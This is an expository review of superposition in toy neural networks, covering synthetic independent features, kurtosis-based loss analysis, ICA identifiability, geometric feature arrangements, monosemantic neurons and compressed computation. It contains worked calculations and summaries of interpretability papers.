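Labels on natural data do not list all the features a network learns. The ten class names in CIFAR-10, for example, do not cover the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues' networks learned from. Elhage and colleagues say that superposition is hard to study in real models because there is no ground truth for the features. But in a toy model, the column Wᵢ of the weight matrix shows which neurons respond to feature i and how strongly. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) uses these columns to identify the features that several small networks share, then compares how each network arranges them.

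However, a network won't necessarily represent a feature just because researchers declared it. If the task never requires x₃, training does not push the network to preserve it. Jermyn and colleagues therefore chose tasks for which the declared features are useful, such as recovering every feature from a compressed mixture of them. This gives them reason to expect the network to encode these features, so they can measure how many neurons respond to only one of them.

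Making features independent prevents a mistake that is common with natural data, which is to conclude that a neuron detects one feature when it actually responds to another that occurs alongside it. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 for fur and 0 for ears, and each feature is active in 10% of samples with an average strength of 0.5. If the two are independent, the neuron's average activation is 0.05 whether or not ears are present. But if fur and ears always occur together, its average activation is 0.5 when ears are present and 0 when they are not, so a researcher who looked only at the neuron's activations would conclude that it detects ears.

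With synthetic data, the researcher could avoid this mistake even if the features were correlated, either by reading the weight of 0 or by feeding in a sample with ears and no fur. Independence matters more for deciding what a mixed neuron means. If fur and ears always come together, a neuron with equal weights for both may be mixing two features, or it may represent a single feature, "animal", which is the same problem as with cat+car. If the two are independent, nothing in the data ties them together, so "animal" can't be the explanation.

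*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) adds one condition to this conclusion. The features must be independent, and they must also not interact in the process that generates the data, so each must affect the correct output separately. Neurons that combine such features "can be confidently called polysemantic".

If the correct output were (x₁ + x₂)², it would depend only on the sum of x₁ and x₂. A neuron that adds them with equal weights would compute that sum, which could reasonably count as a feature even though x₁ and x₂ are independent. In the model that Scherlis and colleagues study, each feature contributes separately to the output, so there is no such doubt about what to count as a feature.

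### What independence does to the loss

The correct output in their model is y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the features and squares it. The network then adds up the neurons' activations and a bias b. With one neuron per feature, it could solve the task perfectly by giving neuron i a weight of √vᵢ for feature i and 0 for the others. With fewer neurons than features, some features have to share neurons or go unrepresented.

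Sharing causes interference because of the square. A neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ computes

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² = w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂² + 2w₁w₂x₁x₂.

The correct output contains x₁² and x₂² but not the product x₁x₂. Adding up all the neurons, the network multiplies xᵢ² by ‖Wᵢ‖², the squared length of column Wᵢ, and each product xᵢxⱼ by 2Wᵢ·Wⱼ, which is zero if the two columns are perpendicular. For two features, the network's error is therefore

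d₁x₁² + d₂x₂² + 2gx₁x₂ + b,

where dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ and g = W₁·W₂.

The loss is the average of the squared error. Squaring the four terms gives ten, and each contains the average of some product of x₁ and x₂, known as a moment. Scherlis and colleagues assume that every feature has mean 0 and variance 1. Independence then makes the moments simple, because the average of a product of independent variables is the product of their averages (E stands for "average"):

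- E[x₁x₂] = E[x₁]E[x₂] = 0.
- E[x₁³x₂] = E[x₁³]E[x₂] = 0, and likewise for E[x₁x₂³].
- E[x₁²x₂²] = E[x₁²]E[x₂²] = 1.

The only moment left to specify is E[x₁⁴]. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, this is the kurtosis, k, which is high when a variable is usually near zero but occasionally far from it. The average loss is

E[L] = k(d₁² + d₂²) + 2d₁d₂ + 4g² + b² + 2b(d₁ + d₂)

= (k − 1)(d₁² + d₂²) + (d₁ + d₂ + b)² + 4g².

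The bias appears only in the middle term, and setting b = −(d₁ + d₂) removes that term. With more features, moments such as E[x₁²x₂x₃] and E[x₁x₂x₃x₄] vanish for the same reason, and the result is

E[L] = (k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

The first sum measures how far each feature's own contribution is from the correct one. The second measures the overlap between features. This overlap makes the output depend on products that have no effect on the correct answer. Scherlis and colleagues call these false dependencies "hallucinated correlations".

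The loss separates so neatly only because the features are independent. Suppose instead that x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and that v₁ = v₂ = 1. The correct output is then 2x₁², and a single neuron computes it with zero loss whenever its two weights add up to √2 (about 1.41), as with (1.41, 0), (0.71, 0.71) or (0, 1.41). A researcher who found one of these pairs could not infer from the weights whether the network needed the first feature, the second or both.

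### When features share a dimension

The kurtosis k determines whether sharing a neuron between features lowers the loss. For example, there might be one neuron and two independent features with v₁ = v₂ = 1. If the neuron represents only the first feature, with weights (1, 0), then d₁ = 0, d₂ = −1 and g = 0, so the loss is k − 1. If it uses the same weight w for both, the loss is 2(k − 1)(w² − 1)² + 4w⁴. This is smallest when w² = (k − 1)/(k + 1), where it equals 4(k − 1)/(k + 1). That is lower than k − 1 only if k is greater than 3.

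A variable that is uniform between −a and a has a variance of a²/3 and a fourth moment of a⁴/5, so its kurtosis is (a⁴/5)/(a²/3)² = 9/5 = 1.8. If the variable is active with probability 1 − S and otherwise zero, both moments are multiplied by 1 − S. Because the formula squares the variance, the kurtosis becomes 1.8/(1 − S). It exceeds 3 when 1 − S is below 0.6, so sharing is beneficial if each feature is active in less than 60% of samples.

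When features are always active, k is 1.8, and the loss is 0.8 for a neuron that represents one feature and 1.14 for a neuron shared by two features. When each feature is active in 10% of samples, k is 18, and the losses are 17 and 3.58, respectively. Sharing gives the lower loss when features are sparse because the product x₁x₂ is nonzero only when both features are active, while ignoring a feature causes an error every time that feature is active.

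The 60% threshold does not apply directly to the synthetic features of Elhage and colleagues, because their values run from 0 to 1 and so do not have a mean of 0. Once the mean is subtracted, the kurtosis of these values passes 3 when the features are active in about 41% of samples. Elhage and colleagues also use a different task and activation function, so even the 41% figure is only a rough guide to when features in their network would share dimensions.

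For larger networks, Scherlis and colleagues describe sharing by a feature's *capacity*, the fraction of a dimension that it receives:

Cᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

The sum includes j = i. A feature whose column is perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1, and an ignored feature has capacity 0. The two features that share a neuron equally each have capacity ½. The capacities can add up to at most the number of neurons, so training has to divide a limited total among the features.

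Writing nᵢ for ‖Wᵢ‖², the overlaps of feature i with all other features add up to nᵢ²/Cᵢ − nᵢ². The loss therefore becomes

E[L] = (k − 1) Σᵢ (nᵢ − vᵢ)² − 2 Σᵢ nᵢ² + 2 Σᵢ nᵢ²/Cᵢ.

Each term now involves a single feature, so features affect one another only because they share the capacity budget. If k is above 3, each increase in a feature's capacity reduces the loss by less than the one before, and spreading the budget over many features can give a lower loss. If k is below 3, each increase reduces the loss by more than the one before, so the loss is lowest when the most important features each get a whole dimension and the rest get nothing.

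Scherlis and colleagues work out the boundaries for a network in which all features but one are equally important. The table applies their formulas to six features and three neurons. Five of the features have an importance of 1, and the importance of the sixth varies.

| Chance that a feature is active | Kurtosis | The network ignores the sixth feature if its importance is at most | The sixth feature gets a full dimension if its importance is at least |
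|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 6 | 0.53 | 1.56 |
| 10% | 18 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
| 1% | 180 | 0.02 | 2.46 |

Between the two boundaries, the sixth feature shares dimensions with others. At 60%, there is no such range, and the feature goes straight from being ignored to having its own dimension. The range widens as features become rarer, mostly because the network stops ignoring unimportant features. Scherlis and colleagues found the same general pattern when they trained networks with ReLU and GeLU, a smoother relative of ReLU, instead of the square.

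A feature can have a full dimension to itself and still be spread over several neurons, as in the earlier example of polysemanticity without superposition. This is possible because the output of the quadratic network depends only on the lengths of the columns and the overlaps between them, and rotating all the columns together changes neither.

### Why the values should not be Gaussian

Even when the declared features are independent, another list of features may be just as reasonable. Suppose an experimenter generates two independent variables, z₁ and z₂, and a colleague rotates the axes by 45 degrees, describing the same samples by p = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and q = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. If p and q are also independent, the colleague's list is as good as the experimenter's, and a neuron that responds only to z₁ responds to a mixture of p and q.

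This happens when z₁ and z₂ have Gaussian (bell curve) distributions with mean 0 and equal variance. With a variance of 1, the probability density at a point is proportional to e raised to the power −(z₁² + z₂²)/2, which depends only on the point's distance from the origin. The cloud of samples is therefore round and looks the same after any rotation. The variables p and q are also independent Gaussians with the same variance, so no one could tell from any number of samples which pair the experimenter had used. If the variances differ, one can rescale the variables to have equal variance and then rotate them.

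Uniform variables, by contrast, become dependent when rotated by 45 degrees. If z₁ and z₂ are uniform between −1 and 1, the samples fill a square, which the rotation turns into a diamond. When p takes its largest value, 1.41, both original variables must be 1, so q must be 0. When p is 0, q can be anything from −1.41 to 1.41. Knowing p therefore gives information about q. The dependence is more obvious with sparse variables. Whenever only z₁ is active, p and q are equal, so they tend to be active together, just like cat+car and cat−car.

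These examples illustrate a general result from independent component analysis (ICA), a set of methods for recovering independent variables from mixtures, such as separate voices from the recordings of several microphones. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) writes the model as X = AZ + μ, where Z contains the independent variables, A mixes them and μ is a constant shift. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) states that when there are as many mixtures as variables, X determines the original variables up to their order and scale, provided that none of them is constant and at most one is Gaussian. One Gaussian is allowed because the rotations that prevent recovery require at least two.

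*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains the result through the central limit theorem, by which sums of independent variables tend to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves. The original variables are therefore the least Gaussian directions in the data. For example, a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. Adding two independent features with a kurtosis of 18 and dividing by √2 gives a variable with a kurtosis of 10.5. Doing the same with two independent uniform variables changes the kurtosis from 1.8 to 2.4, which is also closer to 3.

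A variable can have a kurtosis of 3 without being Gaussian. The centred uniform feature that is active in 60% of samples has a kurtosis of exactly 3, but it is zero in the other 40%, which never happens with a Gaussian. Forré notes that the ICA result requires only that the variables are not Gaussian, so an analyst could still recover such features from the data. The loss of the quadratic network, however, depends on the features only through their kurtosis. With k = 3 and two equally important features, a single neuron has the same loss of 2 with weights (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) or any other pair whose squares add up to 1, so training does not favour the original features over their mixtures.

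Elhage and colleagues similarly found that when all their features were always active and equally important, the network represented them along arbitrary directions, even though the features were uniformly distributed rather than Gaussian. Independence and non-Gaussianity therefore justify the experimenter's list of features, but the list will be visible in the weights only if the loss also distinguishes the features from their mixtures. In these toy models, the loss usually does so because the features are sparse.

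The ICA result applies to the generated list of features, where every feature has its own number. It doesn't guarantee recovery of the features from a layer in superposition, because standard ICA assumes as many variables as measurements, and such a layer has more features than dimensions. Its neurons also add up many features, which makes their activations more Gaussian than the features themselves.

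### Earlier data sets with independent factors

Researchers used independent, known features in image data before they used them to study superposition. In *disentanglement* research, they try to train networks whose internal variables each correspond to one factor behind the data, such as lighting or an object's rotation. To measure success, they have to know the factors. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) says that the available measures therefore restricted the field to synthetic data.

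A standard example is dSprites, a dataset of 64×64-pixel black-and-white pictures that Matthey and colleagues introduced in 2017. Each picture shows a single shape. As *Is Disentanglement all you need?* (2021) describes, a program generated the pictures from one colour, three shapes (a square, an ellipse and a heart), six sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination appears exactly once, which gives 737,280 pictures and makes the factors exactly independent. For example, a third of all the pictures show a heart, and so do a third of the pictures at any given position.

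dSprites has only a few factors, and they are not sparse, since every picture has a shape, a size and a position. Elhage and colleagues point out that disentanglement research often assumes a small number of important variables, whereas they are interested in large numbers of rare features that matter little individually. Their toy models also take the list of features itself as input, while a network trained on dSprites gets pixels and has to work out the factors. The pixels don't always determine them. For example, a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so the picture doesn't show its full rotation.

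Known factors do not have to be independent. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* measured how the positions and sizes of objects change in YouTube videos, then created simple shapes that changed in the same way. The position and size of every shape were known, but these factors depended on one another as they do in real videos.

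## Reading synthetic features in the weights: a worked example and two experiments

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a network that learns only one table of weights and one list of biases, so a researcher can read them all. The network compresses n feature values into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then estimates the original values from those numbers.

### A model with one table of weights

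The table W has m rows and n columns, with one column per feature. If the features have strengths x₁ to xₙ, the compressed layer holds h = Wx, which is the sum x₁W₁ + … + xₙWₙ. To restore the list, the network multiplies h by Wᵀ (the same table with its rows and columns swapped), adds a bias for each feature and applies ReLU:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Because the network uses W for both steps, there is no doubt about which direction represents feature i. The network writes the feature along Wᵢ and reads it along Wᵢ. The loss for one sample adds up the squared errors, each multiplied by the importance Iᵢ of the feature:

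L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

Written out for one feature, the output is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ).

The feature's own contribution is ‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ. The network stores the feature at full strength if the column's length is close to 1 and leaves it out if the length is close to 0. The sum over the other features is interference. Its coefficients Wᵢ·Wⱼ are the off-diagonal entries of the n × n matrix WᵀW, which has the squared lengths on its diagonal. This matrix can have 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else only if the network has at least as many dimensions as features.

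The bias also helps show how the network treats a feature. If the network doesn't represent a feature, its best constant output is the feature's average value, so the bias is positive. For features that share dimensions, a negative bias can cancel small amounts of interference.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with three features in two dimensions. Their columns have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, so every off-diagonal entry of WᵀW is −0.5. All biases are zero. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 0.8, the three sums are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. ReLU turns the negative sums into 0, and the network restores the list perfectly. If feature 2 is also active, at strength 0.6, the sums are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.7, so both features come out too weak. If all three are active at the same strength, their columns cancel and h is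 (0, 0). This is also the value of h when no feature is active, so no method of reading the layer could tell the two cases apart.

### The share of a dimension

To measure how much room a feature receives, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes j = i. The numerator is large if the network stores the feature, and the denominator grows as other features overlap with its direction.

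Suppose two features have opposite columns of length 1, and no other feature uses that dimension. The denominator is 1² + (−1)² = 2, so each feature has Dᵢ = 1/2. In a regular pentagon, five columns of length 1 point 72 degrees apart. Each column has a dot product of about 0.31 with the two columns at 72 degrees and about −0.81 with the two at 144 degrees. The denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81², which is 2.5 when the dot products are not rounded, so Dᵢ = 2/5. The five shares add up to the two available dimensions.

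Shi and colleagues note that Dᵢ is the same quantity as what Scherlis and colleagues call capacity, since multiplying the numerator and denominator by ‖Wᵢ‖² turns one formula into the other. They also warn that Dᵢ describes only the arrangement of the columns. It does not measure how accurately the network restores a feature, which depends on the bias, the ReLU and how often features are active together.

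In this toy model, every off-diagonal entry of WᵀW is a mistake, because the correct output for feature i never depends on feature j. Researchers don't have a known correct answer for a language model, where a weight between two features may be part of the computation or a side effect of packing. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such side effects interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to explaining a whole model rather than its behaviour on one example. Size alone doesn't identify the important weights. A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread measured how individual weights between features affect the training loss of a real transformer, and found helpful and harmful weights at every size.

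### Two features in one dimension

An example with two equally important features and one dimension is enough to show when sharing the dimension helps. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and an active feature has a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues worked out exact losses for such cases in a separate notebook. The arithmetic below is not theirs, but anyone can check it by hand.

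One option is to store feature 1 and drop feature 2, with W = [1, 0]. The network restores feature 1 perfectly and always outputs the average of feature 2, which is p/2. The loss is then the variance of feature 2. The average of x₂² is p/3, because the average square of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is 1/3, and so

loss when dropping one = p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4.

The other option is to store both features in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and zero bias. The outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only feature 1 is active, they are x₁ and 0, which is correct, and the same holds for feature 2. Errors occur only if both are active. With strengths of 0.7 and 0.2, for example, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.2, the smaller of the two strengths. The average square of the smaller of two uniform numbers is 1/6. There are two outputs, and both features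 are active with probability p², so

loss when sharing = 2 × p²/6 = p²/3.

Sharing gives a lower loss than dropping a feature when p²/3 is smaller than p/3 − p²/4, which holds when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57. At p = 0.1, the loss from sharing is 0.0033, about a ninth of the 0.0308 from dropping a feature. At p = 1, the loss from sharing is 0.333, four times the 0.083 from dropping a feature.

The 4/7 limit depends on the distribution of strengths. Shi and colleagues do a similar calculation for features that are either 0 or 1. In their version, the network outputs 0 for the dropped feature, and sharing is better if p is below 1/2. If the network outputs the feature's average instead, the limit falls to 1/3. Sparsity favours sharing in each case, but the limit varies.

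ReLU is essential to the result. Without it, an active feature 1 with a strength of 0.7 would produce outputs of 0.7 and −0.7, so sharing would cause an error even when only one feature is active. Elhage and colleagues explain with a simplified loss for a network without ReLU why such a network never gains from superposition:

L ∼ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)².

The first sum is the loss from failing to store features, and the second is the loss from interference. With two equally important features, dropping one gives a total loss of 1 + 0 = 1, while storing them in opposite directions gives 0 + 2 = 2. When only one feature is active in the network with ReLU, negative interference adds no loss, so the 2 becomes 0.

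A poor score from a linear probe is weak evidence that a network does not store a feature. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear reading of either feature from h = x₁ − x₂ accounts for only half of its variance, however rare the features are, while a ReLU reading accounts for nearly all of it when they are rare.

A third candidate is W = [0.71, 0.71]. Both outputs are then the average of x₁ and x₂, and the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as when the network drops one feature. The weights look as if the network represented a combined feature like cat+car, but the features are independent and the correct output treats them separately. Shi and colleagues report that Tom McGrath, in a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that a version of the network without biases can settle near this solution when the features are common and both are important. He called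 this the "confused feature" regime. Without a bias, the network cannot output the average value of a dropped feature, so dropping one gives a loss of p/3 and the confused solution has a lower loss.

### Five features in two dimensions

The first experiment that Elhage and colleagues describe has five features of different importance and two dimensions. They trained the same network on data with different levels of sparsity:

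| Chance that a feature is zero | What the columns of W look like |
|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important features are perpendicular, and the other three have columns of length zero |
| 80% | The four most important features form two opposed pairs, and the fifth has a column of length zero |
| 90% | All five features form a pentagon |

At 0%, the network acts like principal component analysis, keeping the directions that matter most and discarding the rest. At 80%, each dimension holds an opposed pair of features, as in the calculation above. The two pairs are perpendicular, so a feature can interfere only with its partner.

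The pentagon fits in one more feature, but its features interfere with each other. If one feature is active with a strength of 1, its two neighbours receive 0.31 each, which ReLU does not remove because it is positive. A negative bias can remove this interference, but doing so completely while still giving the active feature an output of 1 would require a bias of −0.45 and columns with a squared length of 1.45. A feature with a strength of 0.5 would then come out as 0.28, and any feature weaker than 0.31 would disappear. Elhage and colleagues found that networks use a slight negative bias and slightly longer columns, which removes some of the interference and preserves more of the weak features.

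The same progression appeared with 20 features and five dimensions. On dense data, WᵀW had 1s on the diagonal for the five most important features and 0s for the rest. As the features became rarer, superposition began among the less important ones, and the most important features kept their own dimensions until later. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way.

### The phase diagram

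In these experiments, several features change at once, so it is hard to see what determines whether and how the network represents any one of them. Elhage and colleagues therefore went back to two features and one dimension. They kept the importance of feature 1 at 1, varied that of feature 2 from 0.1 to 10, and varied the chance that a feature is active from 100% down to 1%. For each combination, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

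The resulting map has three regions. The network leaves out feature 2 if it is unimportant, uses the whole dimension for it if it is much more important than feature 1, and stores both in opposite directions if they are rare enough and similar enough in importance. Elhage and colleagues compare the map to a phase diagram in physics, which shows whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas at each temperature and pressure.

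The losses above give approximate borders. If feature 2 has importance I, dropping it gives a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4), dropping feature 1 gives p/3 − p²/4, and sharing gives (1 + I)p²/6. At p = 0.1, sharing has the lowest loss for any I between about 0.06 and 17.5. At p = 0.5, the range is 0.67 to 1.5, and when p is above 4/7, no value of I gives sharing the lowest loss.

As I rises past the lower border, the best weight for feature 2 jumps from 0 to −1 because the two solutions have separate loss curves, and the best solution changes where the curves cross. Elhage and colleagues therefore call this a phase change. They found similar borders with three features in two dimensions, where the network can also pair the two original features and give the additional one its own dimension.

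The theoretical version of the map compares only the three solutions that Elhage and colleagues thought natural, which leaves out the confused solution. The trained version shows the solution that training reached, which may not have the lowest possible loss.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Larger sets of features can share dimensions in more ways. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. They estimated the number of stored features by summing the squared lengths of the columns, since each stored feature contributes about 1. Over a wide range of sparsity, the networks stored about 60 features, or two per dimension, nearly all of them in opposed pairs.

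The values of Dᵢ for individual features also clustered at a few fractions, and each fraction corresponds to a shape:

| Dᵢ | Arrangement of the columns |
|---|---|
| 3/4 | Tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions) |
| 2/3 | Triangle (three in two) |
| 1/2 | Opposed pair (two in one) |
| 2/5 | Pentagon (five in two) |
| 3/8 | Square antiprism (eight in three) |
| 0 | Feature not stored |

These shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel one another spread out on a sphere. The toy model is similar because its columns interfere less when they point away from one another. If it stores a fixed number of equally important features at full strength, interference is the only part of the loss left to reduce.

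Larger arrangements often consist of smaller ones in perpendicular spaces. Five points on a sphere, for example, can form a triangle around the equator with one point at each pole. Elhage and colleagues found Dᵢ = 2/3 for each point in the triangle and 1/2 for each point in the pair, rather than the 3/5 each would have if all five shared the three dimensions equally. Features in the triangle cannot interfere with those in the pair, so several sources of interference are less likely to add up.

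They also varied how often one feature of a pentagon was active, to see how stable the shape is. Each feature was initially active in 5% of samples. When they made one more common, the other columns moved away from its column. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution switched to two opposed pairs and did not represent the rare feature.

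Elhage and colleagues say that some of this seems "too elegant to be true" and may be peculiar to their model. The model of Scherlis and colleagues gives evidence for that suspicion. It squares its sums instead of applying ReLU, and its features tend to form one large block rather than many small shapes. In both models, features tend to share dimensions when they are rare, so that is a safer conclusion than the list of shapes.

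In the experiments with pentagons, training often stopped at an arrangement that was not the best one, because moving from one shape to another would have raised the loss on the way. To find the best solution, Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the run with the lowest loss. Even with the data and the loss function known exactly, they could not predict the weights that a single run would produce.

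### The same loss with different neurons

The compressed layer in this toy model has no privileged basis, so it makes little sense to ask which *neuron* represents a feature. The layer's weights do show which features share a dimension.

Jermyn and colleagues studied that question by adding a layer of neurons. They generated 512 features and used a fixed random matrix to compress them into 64 numbers, which were the network's input. A layer of 1,024 neurons processed this input, and a final layer of weights produced 512 outputs. In their main task, the network had to recover the original strengths of the features. Each feature was active with probability 1/64, so a sample contained eight active features on average. The network had twice as many neurons as features, so it could give every feature its own neuron.

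To find out whether it did, they activated one feature at a time at a strength of 1 and recorded every neuron's response. A neuron's monosemanticity score is its strongest response divided by the sum of its responses to all 512 features:

rᵢ = maxⱼ hᵢ(Fⱼ) / Σⱼ hᵢ(Fⱼ),

where hᵢ(Fⱼ) is the activation of neuron i when only feature j is active. (The full formula ignores negative responses and adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A neuron with a response of 0.6 to one feature, 0.2 to another and none to the rest scores 0.75. Jermyn and colleagues counted neurons as monosemantic if they scored above 0.999. The threshold is arbitrary, but many neurons scored almost exactly 1, so they formed a distinct group.

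They then trained the same network with different learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, but doesn't change the data or the loss function. All the networks ended with practically the same loss, but their neurons were very different. At low learning rates, many neurons were polysemantic, and most of these fired for a large share of the features. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The remaining four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999.

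Monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while polysemantic neurons had positive ones. A negative bias makes sense for a neuron that detects one feature. The random matrix squeezes 512 features into 64 numbers, so other active features usually push the neuron's sum slightly up or down. The negative bias keeps the neuron silent until the sum is large enough to suggest that its own feature is present. When a feature had two monosemantic neurons, they worked together to separate probably real signals from probable interference and estimate the strength of the real ones, rather than simply storing the feature twice.

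This suggested a way to control the outcome. Jermyn and colleagues started training with an average bias of about −1. At first no neuron fired, so the loss could not be used to update the weights. They therefore shrank the biases slowly towards zero until neurons began to fire and ordinary training took over. They turned the shrinking off for the second half of training. Networks trained this way were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with a comparable loss.

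Even these networks kept a small group of polysemantic neurons: 65 for an input with 64 dimensions, 33 for 32, and 130 for 128. These neurons mainly passed on a rough linear copy of the input, which let the network assign some confidence to weak features that the monosemantic neurons would miss. Jermyn and colleagues could explain why there were about as many of these neurons as input dimensions, but not why there were always slightly more. They could not work out how the most polysemantic networks solved the task.

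### How far the result goes

The experiment shows that the data and the loss do not determine which neurons respond to which features. Two copies of the same network could be trained on the same synthetic features and reach the same loss, yet only one might have interpretable neurons. Polysemantic neurons therefore do not prove that a network had too few neurons to give each feature its own.

This is a problem for defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. These networks were large enough, and the features were known, independent and useful for the task, but whether they received their own neurons still depended on the learning rate and the initial biases. The definition would therefore have to specify how the network is trained as well as how large it is. Shi and colleagues describe similar results by Lecomte and colleagues in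 networks with room for every feature. Random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for several features, and training then preserved the overlap.

The result held for GeLU, a smoother activation function, for features whose frequencies followed a power law, and for a task in which the network had to convert one random compression into another. But when there were fewer neurons than features, the more monosemantic networks sometimes had a slightly higher loss. When features were so common that a sample contained about 128 of them, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no neurons were monosemantic.

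The task also matters. Jermyn and colleagues trained some networks to output the absolute value of each feature, using features that could be negative. In this task, the more monosemantic networks had a *lower* loss. A negative starting bias was no longer enough to produce them, and the researchers also had to use a high learning rate or let the biases shrink more slowly. The neurons may have mattered more because the network has to compute something new to output an absolute value, whereas recovering a feature mostly means copying it.

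### Computing more functions than there are neurons

A network computes in superposition if it evaluates more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues showed that a toy model could do this for absolute values. Adler and Shavit prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that for many tasks, including logical operations on pairs of features, computing m′ features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, so a hundred times as many features raises this minimum more than tenfold. Storing on-or-off features without computing on them takes far fewer dimensions, since that number need only grow with the logarithm of the number of features.

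In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each input. A direct connection carried the inputs to the output, so the neurons only had to compute the ReLUs. The obvious solution is to compute 50 ReLUs perfectly and ignore the other 50. Each ignored ReLU adds 1/6 to the squared error on average when its input is active, because the input is negative half the time and ReLU(x)² averages 1/3 otherwise. Averaged over all 100 functions, the error is 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, apparently because it computed all 100 functions at once.

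Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation". They suspected that it was not quite the same as computation in superposition, because the solution seemed to depend less on sparsity than it should, but they could not confirm this. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies networks that compute logical ANDs, argues that the two were also hard to distinguish in earlier toy models, because those models' hidden layers were narrower than their inputs.

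Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an unintended effect of the design. A fixed random matrix mapped the 100 inputs into a 1,000-dimensional space before they reached the neurons, and the network used the same matrix to read the outputs. The 100 directions in this space were only nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the direct connection leaked a little of every input into every other output. The neurons could lower the loss by correcting these leaks. Their target was in effect ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the leaks, rather than ReLU(x) alone.

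Bhagat and colleagues replaced the original network with an equivalent one in which they could set M themselves. With M = 0 and sparse inputs, the network's loss no longer fell below 0.083. A network trained with leaks returned to this loss as soon as they continued training it without them, so it needed the leaks to keep its advantage, not only to find it during training. The advantage also grew with the size of M, up to a point. Weights they constructed from M alone beat the obvious solution too, though by less than the trained network did. Their title includes "probably" because they do not claim to have explained the trained network completely.

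The weights of the compressed-computation network had looked like superposition. Several neurons contributed to each ReLU, and all 100 functions seemed to be present at roughly 70% of their proper strength. A researcher who read only the weights could easily have accepted the wrong explanation. Bhagat and colleagues could find the mistake because synthetic data allowed them to remove the leaks and keep everything else the same. But the mistake also arose in synthetic data, where the experimenters knew the features but had misjudged what the network was learning to do with them.

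### A change of loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, produced computation in superposition by removing the leaks and changing the loss. Removing the leaks alone had not been enough. They raised the errors to the fourth power instead of squaring them. Their network had 100 inputs, each active with probability 0.02, and 50 neurons, with no direct connection. Heimersheim had worked on both the original model and its refutation.

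Suppose a network can have either errors of 1 and 0 on two functions or an error of 0.8 on each. The squared errors add up to 1 and 1.28 respectively, so the loss is lower if the network computes one function perfectly and ignores the other. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, so the loss is lower if it computes both badly. The trained networks followed this pattern. With squared errors, the network learned half the functions and ignored the rest. With fourth powers, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than that of the obvious solution. Every exponent tried above 2 gave a similar result.

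Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found a similar effect of the loss in 400 small networks. They calculated how much interference remains if one reads the features with the best possible linear method, and compared it with the theoretical minimum for that number of features and dimensions. Interference was 19 to 32 times the minimum in networks trained with squared errors, and within 0.02% of the minimum in those trained with fourth powers of the errors. Random directions also come very close to the minimum, so the low figure shows that the network treats its features evenly, but it doesn't show that training found an especially clever arrangement.

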